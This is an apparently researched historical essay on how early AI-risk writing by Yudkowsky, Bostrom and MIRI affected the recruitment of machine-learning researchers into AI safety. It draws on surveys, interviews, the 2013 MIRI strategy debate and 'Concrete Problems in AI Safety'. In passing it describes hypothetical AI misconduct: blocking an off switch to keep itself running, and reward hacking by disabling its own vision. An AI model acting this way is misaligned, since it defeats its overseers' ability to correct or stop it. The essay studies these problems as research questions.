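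Field found that people who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of those unfamiliar with it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and the safety researchers in the sample would also have strengthened the pattern.

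A small experiment within the survey avoids some of this problem. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings: an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"; an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of superintelligence arriving soon; a passage from Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies; or a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Respondents liked Russell's excerpt best, but their opinions changed little after reading, and none of the differences between the readings was statistically significant. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, roughly 22 for each reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result counts against the idea that a few pages by a respected colleague are enough to change an expert's mind.

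### Knowing a text by hearsay

Widespread unfamiliarity with the early writing weakens both the case that it drew researchers in and the case that it put them off. Scientists who have never read the Sequences cannot have found them arrogant. If seven in ten academics have at most heard of instrumental convergence, few of them can have studied Bostrom's argument for it and found it foolish.

Researchers who had not read the superintelligence writing may still have heard that it was foolish. People pick up opinions of books from reviews, headlines and colleagues, so a book's reputation can reach many more people than the book itself. Peter Gacs, a computer scientist, told Kruel, for example, that LessWrong, which he had glanced at, seemed to be influenced by Kurzweil's books. He had not read those books and knew of them only from conversation and some reviews.

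Gacs did not hold this against Kruel and answered most of the questions. Others were less patient. When Field asked what was wrong with the readings, one respondent objected that a prediction based on growing computing power resembled the thinking in Kurzweil's books. The respondent was probably complaining about Aschenbrenner, who was writing nearly twenty years after *The Singularity Is Near*. Kaufman's interviewee similarly extended a dislike of Yudkowsky to the whole of effective altruism.

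The early writing could therefore have done harm through hearsay, but most of the bad reputation in Kruel's interviews had other sources. The first *Terminator* film appeared in 1984, and both Kurzweil and Warwick were popularising their ideas before 2008. People would still have asked Littman about Skynet if Yudkowsky had never started a blog. The early writers may have been more to blame by 2017, when Kaufman's better-informed interviewees mostly associated the subject with them.

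Favorable opinions also spread by word of mouth. A scientist who has never heard of Bostrom may change research direction after talking to a student who has read his book. Field's figures would count that scientist as unfamiliar with the early writing, and the scientist might honestly say that it had no influence.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the most important cases for judging what moved researchers later, because few ML researchers were more respected and both now warn that AI could endanger civilisation. Hinton had certainly met Bostrom, the early writing's best-known academic author. Khatchadourian watched them talk at a conference and reported the conversation in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom. Hinton said that he did not expect AI before 2070 and described himself as "in the camp that is hopeless". He feared what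 governments would do with it, and thought that intelligence agencies were already trying to abuse similar technology.

Hinton kept working on neural networks even though he already thought advanced AI could turn out badly, so Bostrom did not need to persuade him of that.

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he was leaving Google and said that AI's progress alarmed him. The Rotman School of Management quotes his advice to compare AI with how it was five years earlier and project the difference forwards, which he called "scary." According to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he now thought that AI might become smarter than people in five to 20 years. This moved his earliest date from 2070 to about 2028. He called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" in The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

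These explanations credit what AI systems could do and mention no book or blog. The timing fits too, since Hinton changed course about eight years after he talked to Bostrom and soon after a burst of progress. But the danger he described also changed. In 2015 he talked about governments using AI against people. In 2023 he told Toronto Life that people would have no chance of keeping control if the machines wanted it, a fear much closer to Bostrom's. Better systems can explain why Hinton expected superintelligence sooner, but they do not fully explain why he came to see the machines themselves as the threat. He could have got that idea from Bostrom, a colleague, or thinking about the systems he had helped to create.

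For Bengio, the evidence points more towards the influence of a person, the doctoral student (presumably Krueger) whom Krakovna credited. She named no text, but she was describing someone else's change of mind. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio describes a method he tried first on himself. Because he found it hard to judge the probability of a catastrophe directly, he asked about better-defined events that could lead to one in sequence. He has also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that computer science arguments explain how such catastrophes could happen, including "monsters that could turn against humans" (openparliament.ca). He presents the danger as something a computer scientist can reason about step by step, but that does not show where he first met the argument.

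Progress in AI did not persuade everyone to worry. Littman told Kruel that there was an even chance of human-level AI by 2062 and practically no chance that badly done AI would kill everyone. Kaufman reported in *Conversation with Michael Littman* (jefftk, 2017) that Littman still thought AGI was very far off and saw little value in work on its long-term risks. By September 2025, language models could do a great deal that had seemed remote in 2011, but Littman remained unworried. "Programs are not in charge, they're programs," he said in Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025). Littman and Hinton had watched the same progress, so progress alone cannot explain why Hinton changed his mind.

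### What the late converts found waiting

A defender of the early writing can accept that Hinton and Bengio did not change their minds because of a book. When they did become worried, they found concepts, colleagues and organisations that the early writing had helped to create. Someone who suspects that a machine might resist control can now look up instrumental convergence, read formal work on it and talk to people who have studied it for years. In 2010 that person would have found very little besides Omohundro's paper.

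"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 article in *Science*, illustrates this. Its first two authors, Bengio and Hinton, were late converts, but they wrote it with people who had thought about AI risk for much longer. These included Krueger, Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. Dragan and Abbeel had worked with Russell on "The Off-Switch Game", a mathematical treatment of whether a robot would let its owner switch it off.

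Some of these people had connections to the early writing. Accounts in the names of Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Krueger commented on XiXiDu's 2011 interview with Schmidhuber. All three went on to work on AI safety, and Krueger is probably the student who talked to Bengio. LessWrong could therefore have influenced Bengio through Krueger, even if Bengio never visited it. But commenting there does not show that LessWrong first interested Krueger in AI safety, or that he posted before his PhD.

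Krakovna's connection is clearer. In *Current Issues in AI Safety*, she recalled reading about AI safety on LessWrong as a graduate student at Harvard and thinking it "seemed like a big deal". Tallinn, her co-founder at the Future of Life Institute, was committed even earlier. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) recorded, he put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and argued that doing nothing would be much worse than starting too soon.

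GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky was less sure that starting so early would help. He compared the Singularity Institute's plan to build safety tools to designing Facebook before anybody used the internet. His objection also applies to the claim that early work was ready for the late converts to use. Much of MIRI's mathematics did not suit the neural networks that alarmed Hinton, and later researchers such as Leike had to develop methods for working with real systems. The early writing gave them a statement of the problem and some people who cared about it, but few usable techniques.

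Hinton also needed the existing safety field less than most people would. He was famous enough to put his warning on the front page of the *New York Times*, and he left Google to speak about the danger rather than to join a safety team. An existing safety group and a supervisor who knew the subject would have mattered much more to a doctoral student who became worried in 2023.

### Cause or forerunner

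Resemblance between an early text and a later belief is weak evidence that the text caused the belief, especially here, because people can reach the basic worry by themselves. David Plaisted, a computer science professor, told Kruel that he had long been asking himself similar questions and was surprised that other people were not more concerned. Uther suggested unprompted that AI was more likely to go wrong like the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom follows an order too well, than like the Terminator. In 1995, Russell was already writing about the consequences of success in AI.

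Arbitrary details are better evidence of influence than the broader belief that AI will try to protect itself, which researchers could have reached on their own. Someone who worked out the danger independently would be unlikely to choose paperclips as the example, so the researcher who expected Kruel to mention them must have got them, directly or at second hand, from the early writing. "Coherent extrapolated volition" is just as distinctive, because Yudkowsky coined the phrase. Only 8 per cent of Field's respondents knew that idea reasonably well, which suggests that little of Yudkowsky's own terminology had reached working researchers.

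The order of events also supports this case. Suppose a scientist turns to safety only after both hearing a good argument and seeing a system that makes the danger feel close. A scientist who heard the argument in 2015 and saw such a system in 2022 would change direction in 2022, and would have done the same after first hearing the argument in 2020. The early writing would have made a difference only if nobody else would have supplied the argument by 2022. Somebody probably would have, since Russell published *Human Compatible* in 2019, although his version owed something to Bostrom and Omohundro.

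On this reasoning, the early writing made little difference to when Hinton changed his mind. Bengio's case is less certain, because his conversations with Krueger might have started later, or never, if Krueger had not already been interested. The reasoning does not apply to people who changed direction without waiting for an impressive system. Leike was reading about AGI safety online in about 2012, and Krakovna was reading LessWrong at Harvard soon afterwards, when the best neural networks were labelling photographs and learning to play Atari games.

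## Whether a plainer presentation was available, and whether it worked

Anyone who says that the early writing did harm is comparing it with something better that people could have written instead. If nobody around 2010 was able and willing to describe the danger in terms familiar to ML researchers, then without Yudkowsky's essays, the scientists who disliked them would have read nothing about it. If a plainer version was possible, the lack of one did harm. Several people eventually wrote one, some of them after arguing with MIRI about whether it would work. MIRI published two of those conversations.

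### The argument of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, met three people from the effective altruism movement who doubted MIRI's strategy. Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI published a summary that all five had approved and a 62-page edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*.

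Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained himself. He thought it needed to become an academic field like string theory, with a large and varied community of very able people, so MIRI should try to convince researchers in Steinhardt's part of computer science that the danger was real. He agreed with Yudkowsky that most people had little intelligent to say about Friendly AI, but he blamed a lack of interest. He considered academics brilliant at attacking problems they had picked, and he expected them to improve at this one as soon as they took it seriously.

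Yudkowsky doubted that they would make progress. In his experience, people who proposed a design for a safe AI did not then ask how it could fail, as a computer security expert would. He did not claim to know why, and said he would believe people could do this when he saw it. He also could not picture how a whole field could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an unsafe one several years earlier. He added that nanotechnology advocates had tried to engage academics and failed.

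Neither Yudkowsky nor Muehlhauser rejected universities altogether. Muehlhauser said that engaging academics was a large part of his job, and Yudkowsky had just lectured at MIT. The disagreement was partly about which academics to approach. MIRI had been courting mathematicians, and Steinhardt was not sure they had the best skills for the work. Because MIRI wanted mathematicians, it had little reason to write for people who train neural networks, and this may explain some of what ML researchers disliked about its output.

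Amodei proposed the plainest approach, which was for MIRI to explain in ordinary English why people ought to care, with enough detail to show what problem it wanted solved. He thought academics would be clever enough to do the rest. Yudkowsky said this was possible but did not expect it to work. He thought MIRI had to make a problem mathematically precise, which was at least half the work, before outsiders could contribute. The summary lists Steinhardt on Amodei's side, but in the transcript Steinhardt told Yudkowsky that the mathematical approach would attract more people, because whoever finished the last part of a problem would get an easy paper.

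One of two relevant misunderstandings at the meeting concerned the "Löbian obstacle", the logical difficulty a program has in proving that it can trust a successor that reasons the same way. Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say several times that this was not a big obstacle to building AI, and had assumed he meant it was a small one. Yudkowsky meant that it might not be an obstacle at all. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he was puzzled that he had such trouble explaining this. Steinhardt had misread the purpose of MIRI's mathematics even after several conversations with Yudkowsky, so an ML researcher who spent an hour on it had little chance of understanding that purpose.

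The other misunderstanding counts against Amodei's proposal. Yudkowsky described, in English, an AI that would not stop people from pressing its off switch. Steinhardt suggested a program that halts whenever it reads a 1 in its input. Yudkowsky replied that this was a property of the machine, not of the mind running on it. An AI trying to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks would still have the same reason to keep itself running as Omohundro's chess robot, and might put its hand in front of the button. They went through several more versions before Steinhardt was confident that he understood, and he then said that researchers would have to solve other problems first. Russell and his colleagues later analyzed the off switch mathematically, so academics could make progress on it, but Yudkowsky's first description in English had not been enough for Steinhardt, a well-informed student,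 to understand the problem.

The meeting also exposed a gap in Yudkowsky's knowledge of ML. He had been arguing that AI developers first look for something that works and only then try to understand it. Amodei thought this applied mostly to early neural networks, and Yudkowsky recalled a time when people had admired such networks because nobody understood them. Steinhardt pointed out that they were still around. "They're still there but they lost, right?" Yudkowsky asked. Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky then distinguished the older networks from deep belief networks, a newer type that he considered more transparent, but Steinhardt said these were the same thing under new branding.

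This was a year after AlexNet, and an ML researcher in the room would have had good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's judgement of the field. The mistake weakens his argument less, because deep networks proved very hard to understand and developers used them anyway, as he had said they would. But the mistake does suggest that a plain account for ML researchers in 2013 had to come from somebody who knew the current systems, and that Yudkowsky was the wrong person to write it, however carefully he chose his words.

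### Steinhardt's advice

Steinhardt and Muehlhauser talked again on 21 January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published a paraphrase of the conversation. Muehlhauser blamed MIRI's difficulties with researchers on "inferential distance", the number of reasoning steps between what the researchers already believed and what MIRI had concluded. Steinhardt thought differences in culture and communication were perhaps a bigger problem.

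He would have begun with the harm that badly engineered systems cause. Autonomous systems were becoming more common and people were relying on them more, so researchers needed to work out how to avoid unacceptable errors. A reader could accept this without any view about superintelligence. Steinhardt said that one of the first things he saw on MIRI's website was the orthogonality thesis, which he disagreed with, though he thought the safety problem was really important. MIRI was asking visitors to accept controversial claims that it did not need.

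Steinhardt also wanted MIRI to offer researchers a well-defined next step and a way to measure progress, because people tend to work on what they can evaluate. One problem he suggested came from program analysis, the study of what software will do. Specialists were already fairly good at proving that a program met a formal requirement, but writing a requirement that matched what people intuitively wanted was much harder, and few were trying. He suggested a range of problems, from those in existing systems to those in systems expected a few decades later, in place of abstract reasoning about what AGI would look like.

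He said Yudkowsky's essays were not very clear or concise and were better at "evangelizing for a particular view". They had attracted many people to LessWrong, he said, but they did not suit the people MIRI most wanted for its research, because sceptical readers did not necessarily want something exciting or persuasive. He thought Muehlhauser's drier style would probably do better with academics. Muehlhauser reported that Yudkowsky had a different idea of clarity, by which a clear essay on quantum mechanics would leave readers feeling the many-worlds interpretation "in their bones".

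This is only one student's opinion, but Steinhardt was in the intended audience and already shared the concern, so he had no obvious motive to find fault. His remark supports two of the rival positions, since he thought the essays had drawn in many readers but were wrong for the scientists.

Muehlhauser replied that the researchers he met had usually never considered the question, rather than weighed MIRI's arguments and rejected them. One might say that AI was 300 years away, then admit to having read nothing about forecasting it. When Muehlhauser asked how much progress the field made per hour of good research, and whether those hours were increasing, the researcher would not have thought about that either. Steinhardt defended the researchers, arguing that even the best forecasters had done badly when predicting that far ahead, and that a scientist's next problem was much the same whether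 AI was 30 or 100 years off. If Muehlhauser's description was accurate, most of these researchers did not know the early writing well enough to be offended by it.

Muehlhauser also told Steinhardt that he had already drafted a version of the plainer case, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs". Some people had been unenthusiastic because they expected it to lead researchers to work on things that were "barely valuable at all". Muehlhauser thought the approach worthwhile, but he doubted it would bring people to the problems Yudkowsky considered useful. He had learned from MIRI's workshops that participants who saw a problem as a logic puzzle could work all day on something close to it that had no value for Friendly AI. He also thought that making a self-improving AGI safe was a different kind of problem from making a self-driving car safe, because nobody could keep testing the AGI, switching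 it off and adjusting it.

MIRI had a plainer presentation by January 2014, at least in draft. The objection to it had some merit, because a sensible organisation might well prefer a few recruits working on the right problem to many working on the wrong one. But that reasoning depended on MIRI correctly judging which problems were right, and Steinhardt, for one, thought its work on decision theory was unlikely to be relevant.

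### The reception of Bostrom's book

Later in 2014, part of the early writing provided a test of clearer presentation. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled that he had once taken experts' lack of support for MIRI as a sign that they had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to give. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and ML. He came to think that their colleagues had no definite reasons to dismiss the subject, and were mostly uninterested in it or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it.

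Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before it came out. He found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more carefully stated, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. The response surprised him greatly. The book received a lot of favourable attention, Russell agreed that the central problem was real, and Karnofsky's friends in ML gave him the impression that many of its points were new to their colleagues.

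A similar argument in a different form met a much better response. This is the closest the history comes to an experiment on presentation, but more than the prose had changed. Bostrom was an Oxford professor with a university press behind him, famous people recommended his book, and neural networks had become far more impressive since Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences. Ng and Etzioni still objected, and one of Etzioni's respondents called Bostrom a scaremonger. Still, the comparison makes it harder to blame the early writing as a whole for faults found mainly in some of Yudkowsky's contributions.

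### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific organisers included Russell, Norvig and DeepMind's three founders, as well as Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009. The institute invited no journalists, and nobody could repeat a participant's statements without permission. Scientists who feared looking foolish could therefore discuss superintelligence there without their remarks being reported in the press.

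The organisers took care over when to introduce the intelligence explosion, the central idea of the early writing. The first day covered law, economics and the future of AI in general. On the Sunday morning, participants discussed how and when human-level AI might arrive, and the organisers asked them in the programme to save questions about machines' goals for the afternoon. The afternoon included a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk as speakers and Yudkowsky on the panel. The idea was now one subject among several, and AI scientists helped to present it. A LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, noted that the guest list mixed famous names with many that the forum's readers would recognise. Steinhardt, Christiano and Sutskever attended.

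The open letter that followed was a call for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it, and by mid-2016 it had about 8,600 signatures. Its broad wording made it easy to sign, which also limits what we can infer from the signatures. GiveWell was unsure whether the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. Its reviewers argued that if the signatories did not, people well placed to examine the question had signed without engaging with it, which was itself a reason to worry.

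Karnofsky did not take the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom's argument either. He was persuaded because neither the conference nor the response to the book had produced the strong counterarguments he had once assumed the experts were keeping to themselves. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. His view had changed considerably since 15 months before the letter, when he told Yudkowsky to hand the problem to better-qualified people.

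### Musk's grants

Applying for a research grant is closer to recruitment than signing a letter, which takes a minute and shows sympathy at most. CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded, announced on 15 January that Musk, who had attended the conference, would give $10 million, most of it for technical AI research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes Musk's explanation that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them. Musk had worried about the subject for years, so the letter probably affected where he sent his money more than what he believed.

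The Future of Life Institute's request for proposals used terms that computer scientists already knew. GiveWell's list of the topics includes verification ("Did I build the system right?") and validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A factory AI that turns the Earth into paperclips would pass the test of verification but fail the test of validity. Applicants did not have to mention paperclips or superintelligence to propose work on these topics.

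Nearly 300 teams applied. In July 2015 the institute chose 37 and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years, or roughly $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,186,000 of the money, and the rest came from Musk. Tom Dietterich, president of AAAI, won a grant to study how a learning system can detect when it is failing in a situation its designers didn't anticipate. Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president, won one for making AI systems explain their decisions. Benja Fallenstein at MIRI received money for work on superintelligent systems, and other grants went to economics, policy and the control of weapons.

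Three projects funded in 2015, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, were to develop ways for AI systems to learn what people prefer by watching them. At the October 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky had asked who was working on how an AI could acquire the right values. Steinhardt did not know of anyone. "I believe that's still going to be true in 30 years," Yudkowsky said. Steinhardt then remembered programs that inferred drivers' goals from how they drove. Yudkowsky thought that these programs chose from a short list of goals their designers had written, and that nobody could list everything people care about. The 2015 projects may not have met his objection, but they do show that a funder could get academics to start on the problem in under two years.

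The grants also give some support to the fear that a safer framing would attract the wrong work. Veloso's project would have made sense to someone who had never heard of superintelligence, and some of the applicants were no doubt attracted by the money. Nate Soares, who had just taken over from Muehlhauser at MIRI, said in an online Q&A in June 2015 that he expected the grants to lead many people to do long-term safety research that might well be useful. But he knew of nobody else working towards a theory of highly reliable advanced agents, which was the aim of MIRI and its three researchers. The plainer appeal had attracted dozens of teams, but almost none of them were going to do the work MIRI thought most necessary.

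### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Amodei and Steinhardt published the kind of paper they had wanted from MIRI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) discusses "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of ML systems. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. The others were Steinhardt at Stanford, Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI.

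"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) acknowledged that public discussion of accidents had concentrated on extreme scenarios involving superintelligence. It argued that people could discuss accidents productively without these scenarios, and that using them could lead to imprecise speculation. It used the example of an office-cleaning robot instead.

| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
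|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal covers the task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | The system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want is too expensive to do often | Throw away something valuable because it cannot ask about every object |
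| Safe exploration | The system does harm while it is still learning | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use its office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", for example, turned the worry about side effects into a research problem. The obvious remedy is to subtract points from a robot's score according to how much the room has changed since the start. The robot will then leave a vase alone, but it will also try to stop anyone else from moving a chair, because that changes the room too. A better penalty compares the present room with the room as it would have been if the robot had done nothing. The chair no longer counts, since the person would have moved it anyway.

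This version also has faults. Doing nothing can be harmful, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as always changing. None of these problems requires a superintelligence, and a student could test each version of the penalty in a small simulation.

Amodei and colleagues suggested such experiments for every problem. One was to train a speech recogniser on a standard data set so that it could estimate its own reliability on noisy or accented speech, where existing systems were usually overconfident. Students who had read *Superintelligence* in 2014 and wondered what to do next now had specific experiments to try.

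Amodei told Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, that his interest in safety came from building machine learning systems. He cited a speech recogniser that did very well on clear American speech but could fail badly on other accents, and Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them "quite thought provoking", but he thought researchers should, for now, keep to the kinds of system that people had already built.

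In the 2013 transcript, Amodei was already debating Yudkowsky's thesis that human values are fragile, and he knew Karnofsky's published criticisms of MIRI well. He was still in biophysics and had not yet worked on speech at Baidu or Google. Whatever first interested him, he knew the early writing before he had the industrial experience he later described to Conn.

The paper's ideas also overlap with MIRI's. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people smile and ends up covering the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found this sort of failure implausible. Three years later, they warned of reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designer never intended. They called it a generalisation of "wireheading", where a system tampers with its own reward, and acknowledged that MIRI had studied wireheading in a more philosophical way. For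 side effects, they cited an informal discussion by Armstrong.

Amodei still took the larger danger seriously. He told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the likely outcome, or who thought that preventing it required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem. He preferred to ask what could go wrong with a system rather than how powerful it was, because a wrongly specified goal could cause trouble in a video game or in an AGI. The plain version was therefore partly a different way to introduce the same concern and partly a milder form of it.

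### Signs of uptake

Other researchers adopted the paper's list of problems and kept using it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, a practical guide from 2021, called the paper a landmark. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the cleaning robot to explain the main safety risks eight years after the paper appeared.

Amodei and colleagues described side effects as a little-studied problem. Within about four years, the problem had tests and rival methods of its own, much like any other topic in ML. The tests included the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds. In one of them, a program has to reach a goal without doing anything it cannot undo. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites these worlds, several competing ways to penalise side effects, and papers from NeurIPS.

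However, citations and methods do not measure recruitment, because a researcher can publish one paper on side effects and go back to robotics, and reference lists do not show how many authors were already worried about AI. When Wiblin visited OpenAI in 2017, it had about 55 staff. Its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, who had both been interested in safety since at least 2013, with a third person due in a few weeks. Amodei said that most of his colleagues supported safety work, but very few did it full-time.

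Researchers also remained reluctant to discuss the distant future. Conn watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and noticed that researchers often insisted people should discuss only short-term issues. The same researchers then described problems of control, transparency and bias in their own work. The paper suited this audience well because they could work on control without changing their minds about superintelligence.

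### Whether the delay was avoidable

The case that MIRI wasted time is fairly strong for the later years. Steinhardt gave his advice in January 2014. A year later, leading AI scientists had signed the open letter, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out 17 months after that. The paper's example of an office-cleaning robot didn't depend on any discovery made in between, and ML researchers had been writing about safe exploration for years. Muehlhauser had a draft of the argument, and critics who understood ML were offering help. Soares in effect accepted part of the critics' case in June 2015, when he said that the biggest change at MIRI would probably be more engagement with mainstream academics, through papers and conferences. But he added that he had many opportunities that Muehlhauser had not had a year before, so MIRI may have been following the change in opinion as much as correcting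 a mistake.

A defender of the early writing would argue that the plain version, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", depended on people already involved in the debate. Christiano, a co-author, had been developing a result from a MIRI workshop in 2013, and one of Musk's grants supported him while he worked on the paper. His co-authors Amodei and Steinhardt had spent a day arguing with Yudkowsky. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks Krakovna, Krueger, Legg and Karnofsky. Tallinn, who became concerned after reading Yudkowsky, helped to fund the Puerto Rico conference, which made the subject easier to discuss, and Krakovna helped to organise it. Without these people, it is hard to say who would have written the paper or paid for the conference.

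Plain language alone had also failed before. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, mentions a proposal, then more than twenty years old, that AI researchers should look for ways to formalise the rule that robots must not harm people. The proposal came from inside the research community, but no large field grew from it. The paper suggests a reason. Side effects and reward hacking become serious when a system can act in a complicated environment, and few systems could do so until shortly before the paper was published. Someone who published the same list of problems in 2009 would have had much less to experiment on.

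This defence shows that the plain version owed a great deal to people whom the early writing had interested or brought together, but not that they needed every feature of that writing. Steinhardt joined the argument although he disliked the style and rejected some of the claims, and there is no sign that the early writing's scorn for academics helped to attract Amodei or Christiano. Schulman and Chris Olah, Amodei's main co-author, may have become interested in the subject some other way. Amodei said only that the authors found they had the same general perspective. They also thanked Sutskever and other prominent ML researchers, and Google Brain encouraged them to publish, so the paper had support well outside MIRI's circle.

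The avoidable delay was therefore probably one to three years, starting when neural networks took off in 2012, rather than the whole period since 2008. Even that estimate may be too high. Amodei and Steinhardt did not need MIRI's permission to write the paper in 2013, but Amodei was then a biophysicist and Steinhardt a student, and few ML researchers would have had a reason to read it. By 2016 Amodei had helped to lead a well-known speech recognition project at Baidu and was publishing from Google Brain. Part of the delay was the time he needed to gain standing among ML researchers.

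## What surveys show about who was drawn in and who was put off

The careers of Amodei, Steinhardt, Leike and Krakovna cannot show how common their experience was. Since 2020, several groups have surveyed larger numbers of people, from dozens to thousands. Some surveyed people who had already joined AI safety or a related field, and others surveyed ML researchers, most of whom had not. None of these surveys was designed to measure the effect of the early writing, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

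### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had led them to their work. Most were involved or interested in "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the distant future and includes preventing disasters from AI or engineered diseases (Rose, *Introduction & Takeaways*).

Open Philanthropy chose whom to survey by asking well-connected advisers, including some in technical AI safety, to recommend people with promising careers, preferably people who had come to their notice since mid-2017. The respondents were therefore not a random sample. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offered each $200, and got 217 answers to a questionnaire that probably took about three hours. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger worry than non-response, which cannot have distorted the results much because almost 90 per cent of those invited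 answered.

According to Open Philanthropy, 39 per cent of the respondents had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 68 per cent had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. But they did not need to know any ML to take part, and some worked on biosecurity or on enlarging the effective altruism movement. The published ranking of influences combines all respondents' answers and has no separate figures for technical AI safety workers, who would be the most useful group for judging the recruitment of ML researchers.

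The questionnaire listed 34 possible influences, including organisations, discussion platforms such as LessWrong, and the written works of particular authors. Respondents marked how far each had helped or hindered their positive impact on the world. According to Open Philanthropy, an item gained 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and lost the same amounts for the three matching answers about hindrance. If someone ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped", the item received the average, (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 point.

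A book that helped two people a lot, slightly helped five and hindered one would therefore score 20 + 5 − 3 = 22. Open Philanthropy also calculated a weighted version:

Weighted score of an item = the sum, over all respondents, of (career weight × points given)

The career weight was the advisers' rough guess at how much good a person's career would do, so one respondent with a weight of 50 counted as much as two with a weight of 25 each. An item's share of the influence was its score divided by the total for all items.

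These numbers depend on some arbitrary choices, such as counting "helped a lot" as ten times "slightly helped", so Open Philanthropy also used three other measures. Before showing respondents the list, it asked them to name the four things in their lives that had most increased their impact. After showing it, it asked them to pick the three most helpful items. It also counted how many people mentioned each item anywhere in their free answers.

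Bostrom's works and Yudkowsky's works were both in the top group on several of these measures, along with 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, Bostrom's institute FHI, and the works of the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong ranked slightly lower, although Open Philanthropy had asked respondents to count Yudkowsky's writing separately from the forum. The writing of one or two people had apparently mattered as much as whole organisations. This is good evidence that the early authors drew people into longtermist work, and it does not rest on a few conversion stories.

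Respondents still gave reading a fairly small share of the credit. When they divided credit among organisations, works and discussion platforms, all written works together received 20 to 30 per cent. On the one measure that also included named individuals, organisations received roughly 40 per cent, direct dealings with particular people 30 per cent and written works 15 per cent, though a book may have led to some of those dealings.

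Open Philanthropy's survey also covered how people first came across these ideas. Another person was involved in 36 per cent of cases, and no individual had introduced more than two respondents. More people first encountered the ideas in school or university classes than in Bostrom's work, which suggests that many of those who credited Bostrom read him after something else had made them curious. A few came through Wait But Why, a popular blog whose long article on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil, so the early writing influenced them indirectly even if they had never read it.

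These answers are an imperfect measure of influence. Seeing an item on a list can lead people to answer whether they like it instead of whether it helped them. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth chose a top influence from the list that they had not put among the most important things in their lives, even though the list included another item that they had. Open Philanthropy also noted that its respondents were "humans filling out very long web forms". The points do not account for whether something else would have had the same effect. Someone who would have heard the same argument from a friend a month later could still truthfully mark a book as having helped a lot.

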